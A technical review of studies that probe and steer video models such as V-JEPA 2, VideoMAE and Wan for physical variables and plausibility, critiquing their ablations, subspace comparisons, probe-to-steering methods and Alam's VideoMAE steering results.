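Attention connects a ball's earlier and later positions. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. A head's range is the distance within the clip between the tokens it connects. The heads in a layer of V-JEPA 2 have broadly similar ranges, except in the Physics Emergence Zone, where some heads that connect only close neighbours appear alongside long-range ones.

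To test whether the short-range connections matter, Joseph and colleagues blocked them only in the zone's layers. For each token, they set the attention weights to all tokens within a chosen distance to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they again added to one. They measured distance in patches across the picture, in time steps of two frames each, or in both. They then checked direction and plausibility, along with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which doesn't involve motion.

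| Attention blocked in the zone | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Blocking both kinds of neighbour nearly wipes out the direction score and removes more than half of the plausibility score's margin over chance (50 percent). ImageNet accuracy barely changes under modest blocking, which suggests that the hidden states aren't damaged in general. At the largest distances, however, ImageNet accuracy falls to a third of its original value, so a low physics score is no longer evidence of a specific effect on physics.

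The researchers conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism. The table supports a weaker claim, that both tasks depend on attention in the zone but don't seem to depend on the same parts of it. Performance on direction hardly drops when the network can't attend to spatial neighbours or can't attend to neighbours in time, but it collapses when both are blocked, which suggests that either source can replace the other. Blocking three time steps is enough to reduce performance on plausibility to chance, while direction keeps an R² of 0.83.

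This experiment is causal because it changes the network and measures the effect, though the measure is again a probe's score. It shows which connections the encoder uses to make direction readable, but not whether V-JEPA 2 uses direction for its own predictions.

### Do direction and plausibility share a subspace?

Joseph and colleagues compared the probes' weights to test whether the encoder uses the same coordinates for plausibility as for the ball's motion, as one might expect if it worked like a physics engine.

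A single probe finds only one direction that can be used to read a variable, so they first collected many. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, fitted another to what was left, and continued until the score approached chance. The removed directions span the subspace from which linear probes can read that variable. At layer 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, where each hidden state has 1,024 coordinates, this subspace had 136 dimensions for direction of motion, 28 for speed and 15 for plausibility.

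To compare two subspaces A and B, they computed

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / dim(B),

where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The result is the average share of a B vector's squared length that lies inside A. It is 1 if A contains B and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

Two unrelated subspaces will still overlap somewhat. On average, the squared length of a random unit vector is spread evenly across all d dimensions, so a k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of it. For the direction subspace, that is 136/1024, or 13.3 percent.

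| At layer 8 | Measured overlap | Expected by chance | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility within the direction subspace | 12.9% | 13.3% | 69.1° |
| Plausibility within the speed subspace | 3.0% | 2.7% | 80.7° |

The angles are principal angles, which pair up the closest-fitting directions of the two subspaces. The averages range from 69° to 83° across the layers the researchers emphasise. Plausibility looks closer to direction than to speed because the subspaces differ in size. An overlap of 136/1024 corresponds to an angle of about 69°, and one of 28/1024 to about 80°. In the last four layers, the direction subspace grows to 400 dimensions and its overlap with plausibility triples to 39 percent, which matches the 400/1024 expected from its size.

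The weights of the probes for the two tasks overlap no more than random subspaces would. Joseph and colleagues take this as ruling out a physical variable shared by the two tasks, but the comparison can't support that conclusion, because a network could share a variable in several ways without any extra overlap.

Most importantly, a network can compute one thing from another and store the result separately. In a spreadsheet, a profit column can depend entirely on the income and cost columns and still be a separate column. An encoder could likewise compare a ball's motion before and after it passes behind a screen, then store whether the motion is plausible along a new direction. Its representations of motion direction and plausibility would then be perpendicular, even though it calculated the second from the first.

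A probe's weights also differ from the way the network stores a variable. Suppose one coordinate holds speed plus the brightness of the scene, and another holds brightness alone. The best speed probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights point partly along a coordinate with no information about speed. If brightness never varied in the training clips, the probe could ignore the second coordinate. The probes compared here were trained on very different videos, plain rolling balls in one case and the IntPhys films in the other, and their weights could differ for this reason alone.

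Direction is also probably not the variable to look for. Whether an object has vanished behind a screen depends on how many objects there were and where they should be. A physics engine would also represent those facts, but the ball experiment does not label them.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* gives another reason not to infer function from geometry. It tested how well direction subspaces transfer and found only moderate geometric alignment (0.35) but a retained causal effect of 0.99. Removing the direction subspace at layer 7 also had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. If two poorly aligned subspaces can have nearly the same causal effect, poor alignment between direction and plausibility cannot show that the network processes them independently. A more direct test would be to remove the direction subspace at layer 8 and check whether plausibility can still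 be read from later layers.

Joseph and colleagues also found that they had to edit dozens of probe dimensions together to change the direction that a probe reads. This is further evidence against engine-like variables, because it is hard to reconcile with a single slot for direction.

### Surprise, a measurement without a probe

The results so far come from classifiers that researchers fitted to labelled videos. Garrido and colleagues instead use the predictor that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned during training. They measure the size of its prediction error, which they call "surprise", so their test needs no fitted classifier.

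The procedure slides a window along the film. The encoder f processes the first C frames of the window, and the predictor p uses the result to predict the representations of the next M frames. A second encoder g, the slowly updated copy from training, computes the representations of the frames that really follow. The surprise at time t is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

Sₜ = ‖p(f(first C frames)) − g(next M frames)‖₁.

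The window then moves forward two frames. For each matched pair of possible and impossible films, the researchers average Sₜ over each film and label the one with the higher average impossible. On IntPhys, this method identified the impossible film in 98 percent of pairs. Untrained networks with the same architecture scored about 51 percent.

The violation itself contributes very little to the error. In the films about object permanence, the average surprise was about 0.57, and the impossible film exceeded its twin by only 0.008. Most of the error comes from everything else that is hard to predict in a scene. That cancels within a pair, but not when the model has to judge one film alone. For single films, the researchers therefore used the highest surprise at any moment in place of the average. On the benchmark's private test films about object permanence, the largest V-JEPA and human viewers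 made these errors:

| Measure | Error on pairs | Error on single films |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, average surprise | 0.3% | 38.3% |
| V-JEPA, highest surprise | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| Human viewers | 12.5% | 24.0% |

The 98 percent is thus a result about matched pairs, and one should not set it directly against a probe's accuracy on single films.

V-JEPA did much worse on two other benchmarks, scoring 66 percent on GRASP, which uses simple rendered scenes, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses filmed ones. It was close to chance on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other. These scores are somewhat favourable to the model, because Garrido and colleagues wanted the best performance it could attain and chose the number of context frames that worked best for each property. With one fixed setting, V-JEPA's scores drop but stay above chance.

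VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, is the most interesting case for the question of reading and writing. Its surprise separated possible from impossible videos only marginally better than an untrained network's. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *Rethinking JEPA* and got 59.4 percent on IntPhys pairs for a VideoMAE-v2 with a billion parameters, against 76.6 to 96.9 percent for V-JEPA 2 models they had trained themselves. Yet probes read plausibility from the largest VideoMAE-v2 fairly easily. Joseph and colleagues found a clear transition in it, and a linear probe fitted by Punzo and colleagues ordered 51 percent of IntPhys 2 scenes correctly, more than for any of the V-JEPA models they tested.

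One explanation is that VideoMAE-v2 represents something about plausibility that barely affects its pixel predictions. Another is that it does affect them, but errors in texture and lighting hide the effect, since even in V-JEPA the violation accounts for little more than one percent of the total error. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the signal that the probe reads inside the model and check whether the prediction changes.

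## What probes read in video generators

A video generator's hidden states depend on the denoising step as well as the layer. To probe them on a labelled video, a researcher therefore has to choose a noise level and find a way to turn the finished video back into a partly noisy one.

### Two ways to get hidden states for a real video

Kneifl and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, add noise. If z is the compressed video and ε is random noise of the same size, a model such as Wan receives

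z_σ = (1 − σ) z + σ ε,

where σ runs from 0 for the clean video to 1 for pure noise. They used six values of σ and report them as signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, 20 log₁₀((1 − σ)/σ), which makes models with different noise schedules comparable. At 0 dB, video and noise have equal weight. At −40 dB, the noise has 99 times the weight of the video. Generators learn by denoising inputs of this kind, so the hidden states should be typical ones. However, the random noise is almost certainly not the noise from which the model would have generated this particular video.

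Esmati and colleagues (June 2026) wanted the states on the path that leads to the video. The sampler follows a learned velocity v from noise at t = 0 to a video at t = 1, in steps of length Δ:

Z(t + Δ) = Z(t) + Δ · v(Z(t), t).

Undoing a step exactly would require the velocity at the earlier point, which is still unknown. They use the velocity at the later point instead:

Z(t) ≈ Z(t + Δ) − Δ · v(Z(t + Δ), t + Δ).

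The accumulated error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step length. Small steps matter more for the probe's accuracy than for the quality of the reproduced video. After an inversion in 20 steps, running the sampler forward still reproduced the video with only mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy for plausibility was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for 100 steps. Inverting in 40 steps recovered most of the lost accuracy.

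Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal depends on the model's exact path, and that adding random noise moves the hidden states off that path. Their experiment supports only part of this, because it varied the accuracy of the inversion. A badly inverted state is off the path, but it also differs from a video with ordinary random noise, so the model may never have been trained on anything like it. Kneifl and colleagues read a ball's speed almost perfectly from videos with added noise, so at least some variables can be read without the exact path.

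*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026), an earlier study that added noise, did get weak results. It probed CogVideoX-2B on generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense. It measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random plausible video above a random implausible one. The best layer reached 0.64, against 0.54 for the noisy input. The labels may explain the weak results as much as the noise does, since human ratings are less clear-cut than the violations built into IntPhys. The videos also came from seven generators, whose styles dominated the hidden states. Probes had an average AUC of 0.61 when trained and tested on videos from the same generator, but only 0.54 when the test videos came from a different one. Much of what they had learned was therefore specific to one generator's mistakes.

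The best noise level depends on the task. *From Image to Video* (2025) found that a little noise gave the best features for most video tasks it tried, while object tracking worked best with none. Probes can detect plausibility at much higher noise levels. In all three generators that Esmati and colleagues tested, the best layer stayed above 76 percent accuracy at every noise level except zero. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It found that layers 10 to 25 of a generator computed almost the same features at each of 50 denoising steps.

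### Speed, direction and gravity

Kneifl and colleagues studied three open models that animate a still image: Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). The researchers simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air under gravity that varies from video to video. Each model received a noisy version of the video, a clean copy of its first frame and an empty prompt.

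They fitted ridge probes to the hidden states and, for comparison, to the model's input (the noisy compressed video and the clean first frame). Both probes used averages over the same tokens. The table gives R² at the object's tokens at 0 dB, averaged over ten layers, with the input's score in brackets.

| Variable | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
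| Rolling direction, x component | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Angle between two colliding balls | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

At this noise level, the input already gives a good estimate of speed. The compression network packs four frames into one, so even a single compressed frame contains some information about motion. Gravity shows up only as a change in speed, and a linear probe on the input estimates it poorly at any noise level.

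Kneifl and colleagues infer that the transformer constructs this information. "Constructs" is a strong word, because a program could also recover gravity from the clean compressed video by locating the ball and fitting a parabola to its path.

At −40 dB, the probe on the input does no better than chance, but speed and direction are readable from the hidden states of Wan and CogVideoX. Wan's compressed clip contains about two million numbers, and a network that combines them can detect a signal too faint to see in any one of them. Open-Sora's scores rise only when the input is much cleaner. In all three models, the variables are readable from the first few layers to the last, without the steep rise that Joseph and colleagues found a third of the way through their encoders.

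### Information at the object's tokens

For gravity, averaging over the object's tokens works far better than averaging over all tokens, even though the object's tokens are only 1 to 2 percent of the total. To check that the tokens' location matters and not just their small number, Kneifl and colleagues also averaged over disks of the same size elsewhere in the frame. One disk stayed at the mirror image of the ball's starting point, and another followed the mirror image of the ball's path. Both gave lower scores than the object's tokens, but a probe could still read direction to some extent from the moving disk.

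That leftover score points to a weakness in the method. The simulator's record of the ball's path determines which tokens are averaged. A transformer's hidden states usually contain some trace of their token's position, so the average may reveal where the ball went even if the model has not detected a ball. The probe on the input cannot expose this leak, because the compressed video carries no comparable position signal. At 0 dB the object's tokens did much better than the moving disk, so the leak explains only part of the result. The researchers did not repeat this check at −40 dB, where the leak could explain more.

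The hidden states for each moment of the clip also contain information about motion from other moments. A single frame doesn't show a ball's acceleration, and a probe on one frame of pixels scored at chance for speed and gravity. For gravity, a probe on one frame of the clean compressed video reached an R² of 0.07 to 0.12, while a probe on the hidden states for the same frame reached 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the model. Attention must have combined information from several moments and stored the result at the ball's location.

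The collision videos show how far this mixing goes. Each ball's speeds before and after the collision are almost uncorrelated. Yet in Wan, probes on tokens from before the collision scored 80 percent as high on the later speed as probes on tokens from after it. The figures were 57 percent for CogVideoX and 51 percent for Open-Sora. Each model received the whole noisy clip, including the part after the collision, and attention connects every token to every other, so what Kneifl and colleagues call anticipation did not require the model to foresee anything.

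### What changes in a new scene

After Kneifl and colleagues refitted the scale and offset of each of their object-level probes for Wan and CogVideoX, the probes mostly worked in new scenes. How well they worked depended on what had changed in the scene.

When a soda can replaced the rolling ball, Wan's unchanged speed probe had an R² of −2.27, far worse than guessing the mean. But its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true speeds, and refitting raised the R² to 0.94. The probe had put the cans in nearly the right order of speed but on the wrong scale. This is a minor problem for steering, because the experimenter needs only the direction from the probe and chooses the steering strength separately.

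Moving the camera from overhead to the side reduced accuracy more, with the median correlation for Wan falling to 0.75. Refitting the scale and offset of the original probes cannot raise R² above the square of the correlation, about 0.56, but new probes trained on the side view reached a median R² of 0.93. The information was still readable, but much of it lay along different directions.

Probes on the average of all tokens transferred well only to the can, with a median R² of 0.77 after refitting. The median was at most 0.10 for a new floor, a new camera angle or more balls. This average mostly reflects the background, which the can doesn't change.

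Open-Sora shows that a high test score in a probe's original scenes does not guarantee that the probe will transfer or that steering along its direction will work. Its probes had a median R² of 0.84 in those scenes but transferred badly, and steering worked least often in this model.

### Plausibility in generators and encoders

Esmati and colleagues asked whether generators also represent plausibility, and whether they do so as well as encoders. They ran IntPhys films and filmed scenes from InfLevel through three generators in reverse, from video towards noise: Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. For the main comparison, they took the hidden states halfway between noise and video, averaged them over all tokens, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. Wan's probes classified 81.27 percent of single films correctly on average, compared with 71.36 percent for probes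 on the 24-layer V-JEPA 2. The other two generators also scored higher than all four encoders tested.

These figures are averages over layers, which lowers the score of a model whose early layers contain little information about plausibility. For example, an encoder that scored 52 percent in the first third of its layers and 81 percent in the rest would average 71 percent, even though most of its layers were as good as Wan's average. Comparing the best layers would be a fairer way to judge how much a probe can read from a model. Wan's best layer reached 88.9 percent. The best layers were in the middle or later part of all three generators, around layer 22 of 30 in Wan. They were not the layers where added noise most reduced the plausibility of generated videos.

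Some of this signal is already present in the compressed frames. Ghorbani's probe read the absolute changes between them and classified 62 percent of single IntPhys films correctly. Wan's 81 percent also includes the InfLevel scenes, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. But the difference is large enough that Wan's layers probably make plausibility a good deal easier to read.

The generators' hidden states encode physical quantities as well as plausibility. For simulated balls thrown along a parabola, Esmati and colleagues could read the starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in every generator. For the starting velocity, Wan scored 0.88 and the other two at least 0.99, although Wan was the best of the three on plausibility. The researchers suggest that Wan's shorter hidden states have room only for the coarse structure of a scene, which helps with plausibility but loses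 detail. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways. The plausibility ranking also changed on IntPhys 2, where LTX did best.

### Why another comparison favours the encoders

Punzo and colleagues, also in June 2026, found a different ranking. LTX-Video did worse than every encoder with their attentive probes, which learn how to combine tokens. The table shows the percentage of IntPhys 2 scenes ordered correctly and the percentage of Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) with both videos classified correctly, for the largest version of each model and its best layer. Chance is about 17 percent for the scenes and 25 percent for the pairs.

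| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

The linear-probe results agree well with those of Esmati and colleagues, who used only linear probes. With these probes, LTX matches the best encoders on IntPhys 2 and scores slightly higher than they do on MVP. The ranking changes only with the attentive probe, which raises the encoders' MVP scores by 46 to 56 points and LTX's by 33. The attentive probe does not improve LTX's score on IntPhys 2.

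Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of probe. A linear probe may be able to extract as much information about plausibility from LTX as from the encoders, while the encoders' separate tokens contain more information for a flexible probe to use, such as the position of each object at each moment.

The choice of benchmark also matters, but less than one might expect. Of the 4,943 pairs that Punzo and colleagues took from MVP, 2,729 come from InfLevel, which Esmati and colleagues also used. Another 2,042 come from GRASP and only 172 from IntPhys. On IntPhys 2, Esmati and colleagues found no clear winner either, as all their generators and encoders scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent on single films. Differences of a few points on that benchmark mean little, because the test set of Punzo and colleagues has only 51 scenes, which gives a score near 50 percent a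 standard error of about seven points.

The two groups also used LTX differently. Esmati and colleagues inverted clips of 97 frames, while Punzo and colleagues used 16 frames and a distilled version of LTX, retrained to generate a video in fewer steps. Either the shorter clips or the distilled model could have lowered LTX's accuracy. The noise level is less likely to have done so, because Punzo and colleagues tried ten levels for LTX and reported the best, which gave it more chances of a lucky score than the encoders had. The best level was 0.1 for the linear probe on IntPhys 2 and 0.8 on MVP, with no steady trend in between, so a researcher who tested only one level could easily have underrated LTX.

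### The model's own estimate

Esmati and colleagues sum up their findings in the phrase "know more than they show". In November 2026, Ghorbani set out to find the same thing in models that generate human movement from text, and mostly failed to. The reason lies in the choice of baseline. At every denoising step, a diffusion model also produces an estimate of the finished sample. In a flow model such as Wan, one gets it by following the current velocity for the remaining time:

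estimate = Z(t) + (1 − t) · v(Z(t), t).

The model computes this estimate from its hidden states and the noisy input, so the estimate cannot contain anything about the outcome that those two lack. A probe on a layer may still beat a simple calculation from the estimate, as it did for balance until Ghorbani tuned both readouts. To show that the layer holds something hidden, a researcher has to add it to the estimate and see whether an equally well-tuned readout improves:

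gain = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate).

Ghorbani recorded 9,000 movements from 250 prompts, using two versions of MDM and a second model, MotionDiffuse. These models output joint positions, so the body's balance or the speed of a fall can be calculated directly from the output. Another set of runs used jumping prompts because the main prompts produced too few falls. The next table gives results for the 50-step version of MDM after a fifth of the denoising. It reports R² for balance and fall rate, and AUC for flight, meaning that no foot touches the ground.

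| Property of the finished movement | Estimate alone | Layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Flight | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate in jumps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

The layer adds nothing for balance or flight. To check whether the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani added an artificial signal to the layer, large enough to raise a linear readout's R² by 0.005. For balance, the procedure detected the signal and measured a gain of 0.013. For flight, the pooled AUC was too close to its ceiling to show the signal, but a score computed among movements from the same prompt at the same frame did show it. The real layer added nothing on that score either.

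The fall rate, or how fast a jumping body will fall, is the exception. Early in denoising, MDM's layers contain information about it that no readout could recover from the estimate. The gain from reading the layers instead of the estimate shrinks from 0.077 after a fifth of the denoising to 0.043 after two fifths, and stays below 0.02 from three fifths on. In MotionDiffuse, the gain started at only 0.025, and one of two repeat fits showed no gain.

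The logic of this test also applies to video generators, because they compute their estimates from their hidden states in the same way, but the numbers may differ. A movement model's estimate lists the joints, whereas a video model's estimate is a compressed video in which someone would first have to find the ball. Neither Kneifl and colleagues nor Esmati and colleagues compared their probes with a readout of the model's own estimate. At 0 dB, where half the input is still the real video, Wan's estimate may well show the ball clearly enough for a tracking program to measure gravity from it. If so, the high R² at the ball's tokens would show that Wan stores gravity in a convenient form, not that its hidden states contain information about gravity that its estimate lacks.

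The video evidence also falls short of the claim about hidden knowledge, because the probes in both studies read properties of videos that the researchers supplied. A generator's hidden states may encode that an object has vanished from a supplied video, yet contain no sign of a problem when an object vanishes from a video the model is generating. Testing this would require recording hidden states during generation, as Ghorbani did for movement.

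The probe directions are still just as useful as candidates for steering. Steering by adding a vector to the hidden states requires a variable that lies along a direction there, whether or not a tracking program could have found the same variable in the decoded estimate. Ghorbani did not test whether the movement models use these directions, and proposes making the next comparison in a video generator, with the fall rate of a tracked object as the label and the model's decoded estimate as the baseline.

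## Turning a probe into a steering vector: the VideoMAE plausibility experiment

Steering with a probe takes two steps once the probe has its weight vector w. The experimenter scales the vector to length one,

v = w / ‖w‖,

and then runs the model on a new clip, replacing the hidden state hᵢ of every token i after the chosen layer with

hᵢ + αv.

The remaining layers process the edited states as usual. The size of α sets how far the states move, and its sign sets the direction. With a plausibility probe, a positive α pushes them towards "impossible". In May 2026, Alam applied this method to VideoMAE and concluded that the model's physical reasoning can be steered as well as read.

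If the researcher standardised the hidden states before fitting the probe, each weight must be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation to convert it back to the model's own units. The recipe also adds the same vector to every token, because a probe fitted to averaged hidden states does not show which tokens carry the variable. If possible and impossible clips differ mainly at the object's tokens, the edit also changes the floor and wall tokens, where the clips may not differ at all.

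### Why a good reading direction may be a poor writing direction

The linear discriminant is a classic classifier with an explicit formula for its weights. Suppose the hidden states of possible clips scatter around a mean μ₀ and those of impossible clips around a mean μ₁. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which contains each coordinate's variance and the covariance of each pair. The weights that separate the classes best are then

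w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, w points along the difference between the means. Otherwise, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ usually gives w a different direction.

Take an invented model with two coordinates, each with variance 1, a covariance of 0.8 between them, and a mean difference of (1, 0). The formula gives

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36,

so w points along (1, −0.8), which is 39° away from the mean difference. The two classes have the same mean in the second coordinate, yet the probe gives that coordinate a large weight. This helps with reading, because the probe uses the second coordinate to cancel chance variation in the first. With normally distributed states and equal numbers of each class, the first coordinate alone would classify 69 percent of clips correctly, and the discriminant 80 percent.

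The extra weight is a drawback for writing. An edit along w that raises the first coordinate by 1 also lowers the second by 0.8, even though the second doesn't depend on plausibility. If later layers use the second coordinate for brightness, the edit changes brightness too. The edit also produces unusual states, because it moves the two coordinates in opposite directions when they normally move together. Within one class, the states have a standard deviation of 0.47 along v, so a step of α = 1 covers more than two standard deviations.

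Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same problem in brain recordings. A surgeon who looked for the largest classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue that has nothing to do with the brain function in question. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives a channel without any information about the class twice the weight of the channel that has it. They call the weight vector a filter and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how strongly each channel changes when the signal changes. For a single filter, they prove that

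pattern ∝ Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the two-coordinate example, this multiplication turns (1, −0.8) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

For a binary label, the pattern is the difference between the two class means. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed using it as the concept activation vector in place of a classifier's weights. To test which vector is more accurate, they added known features to images, such as a time stamp in photos of skin lesions, then ran each image with and without the feature and recorded how the hidden state changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the pattern was closer to this change, but the weights were better at separating images with the feature from those without it.

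In large models, the two vectors can be much further apart than 39°. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared them for 150 probes on two language models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 (73°) in one model and 0.23 (77°) in the other. The pattern and the difference of means pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99.

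None of this proves that the difference of means always steers better. If the later layers combine the coordinates exactly as the probe does, a step along w has the largest effect for its length. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the question in three language models with a family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

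For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two beat the difference of means by 27 to 56 percent. Most of that gain disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering. In nearly every layer they tested, however, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. They advise against reusing a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers. The directions could compare differently in a video model, but the same reason for checking applies.

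### The VideoMAE experiment

Alam used the base-size VideoMAE and 360 labelled IntPhys videos, half of them impossible. IntPhys also has a training set, but it contains only possible events, so it can't be used to train a plausibility probe. Alam used 216 of the labelled videos for training, 72 for validation and 72 for testing, and averaged each video's hidden states over all tokens.

Because 216 videos are few for 768 weights, Alam first reduced the averaged states to 64 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Alam then fitted a logistic regression to these 64 numbers and converted its weights back to 768 coordinates. The reduction drops the directions with little variation, which Σ⁻¹ would amplify most, so the resulting vector is probably closer to the difference of means than a full discriminant would be.

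The next table gives the probe's accuracy at each layer and the results of a test in which Alam added the layer-5 vector to one layer at a time, with α = 10. The flip rate is the share of test videos that the layer-5 probe classifies differently after the edit. Directional purity is the cosine between v and the change in the averaged hidden state at layer 5. The omitted layers all have a flip rate and purity of 0. A dash marks an accuracy that Alam plotted without giving a number.

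| Layer | Probe accuracy | In the zone, according to Alam | Flip rate | Directional purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 69.4% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 69.1% | No | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 67.4% | No | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4 | – | No | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 70.1% | Yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 62.1% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 66.0% | No | 0 | 0 |

Alam defines the Physics Emergence Zone as all layers whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best layer's, which here means at least 65.1 percent. Layers 2, 3 and 11 meet this threshold, although Alam marks them as outside the zone. Applied consistently, the rule would include most of the first half of the network and its last layer.

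Layer 5 is barely ahead of layer 0. The percentages match counts out of 288, the total number of training and validation videos, which would mean the probe got 202 videos right at layer 5 and 201 at layer 0.

### A problem with the 70 percent

The accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation with folds balanced by label. Balancing the labels does not keep the four matched films of an IntPhys set together, and with this benchmark, splitting them can push a probe's score below chance. Suppose a film's averaged hidden state were just the sum of one part from its opening and another from its ending. If s(1→2) is the probe's score for the film that opens on one object and ends with two, the scores of the four films obey

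s(1→1) = s(1→2) + s(2→1) − s(2→2).

Suppose the probe is trained on the three films on the right and learns to score the impossible films +1 and the possible one −1. The fourth film then scores 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, so the probe confidently classifies a possible film as impossible. Real hidden states are not simple sums, but the closer they are to sums, the more a probe tested this way will tend to give wrong answers.

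Alam notes that a logistic regression trained on so few videos can learn a direction opposite to the label. Alam therefore reversed any probe with a validation accuracy below 50 percent and reported 100 percent minus its accuracy. A probe that scored 30 percent because of how the videos were split would be reported as 70 percent. It is unclear whether any of the reported accuracies came from a reversed probe. For a probe that guesses at random on 72 videos, this rule would raise the average reported accuracy from 50 to about 55 percent.

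Joseph and colleagues used grouped folds, which can keep matched films together. Refitting Alam's probes with grouped folds, without reversing any of them, would show how much of the 70 percent remains. The steering results could look just as good if the sign were wrong, because reversing the probe also reverses the steering vector.

### Why the probe's output saturates

Alam steered the 72 test videos, half of them impossible, with values of α from −20 to 20. The table gives some of the results. "Cosine shift" is the same measure as directional purity.

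| α | Mean probability of "impossible" | Flip rate | Cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | about 0 | 0.75 | −0.743 |
| −5 | about 0 | 0.75 | −0.766 |
| 0 | 0.595 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.775 |

The probe's output reaches its limits at α = 5 and α = −5. Alam takes this as evidence of control in both directions, but it follows from the formula. Before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, the probe's score for an averaged state x is

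z = w·x + b.

Adding αv to every token adds αv to the average. The new score is therefore

z′ = w·(x + αv) + b = z + α (w·w)/‖w‖ = z + α‖w‖.

The edit adds α‖w‖ to every video's score. For example, if ‖w‖ were 2 and a video had a score of −1, its probability of being impossible would be 0.27. An edit with α = 5 would raise the score to 9 and the probability to 0.9999, and one with α = −5 would lower the score to −11 and the probability to 0.00002.

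The same would happen if Alam had shuffled the labels before fitting the probe. The weights would then have nothing to do with physics, but they would still have nonzero length, so a large enough α would push that probe's output to 0 or 1 for every video. Saturation therefore doesn't show whether VideoMAE uses the direction.

The flip rates add no information about steering, because any edit that drives all the videos to one side of the boundary would give the same rates. Before any edit, the probe called about 75 percent of the test videos impossible, or 54 of the 72, so it misclassified at least 18 of the 36 possible ones. A strong positive edit flips the 18 videos the probe called possible, a rate of 18/72 = 0.25. A strong negative edit flips the 54 it called impossible, a rate of 54/72 = 0.75.

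The edit moves the average by exactly αv, so the cosine shift (the cosine between this movement and v) should be 1. It is 1 for layer 5 in the layer test, but about 0.77 for the same layer in the sweep. Alam may have edited layers 0, 1 and 5 together in the sweep, an option that the method section describes. Changes from the two earlier layers would then tilt the total shift away from v, though the edit at layer 5 would still add α‖w‖ to the score.

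### The layer test

Alam measured the effect of each edit with a probe at layer 5. Edits at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's classification and edits at layers 6 to 11 did not, so Alam concluded that the relevant physics is located in the zone and the layers before it. But a transformer computes its layers in order, so an edit at layer 6 or later cannot affect the hidden state at layer 5. These later edits would have no effect on the probe for any vector in any model of this kind. If Alam had placed the probe at layer 8, the drop would have come between layers 8 and 9.

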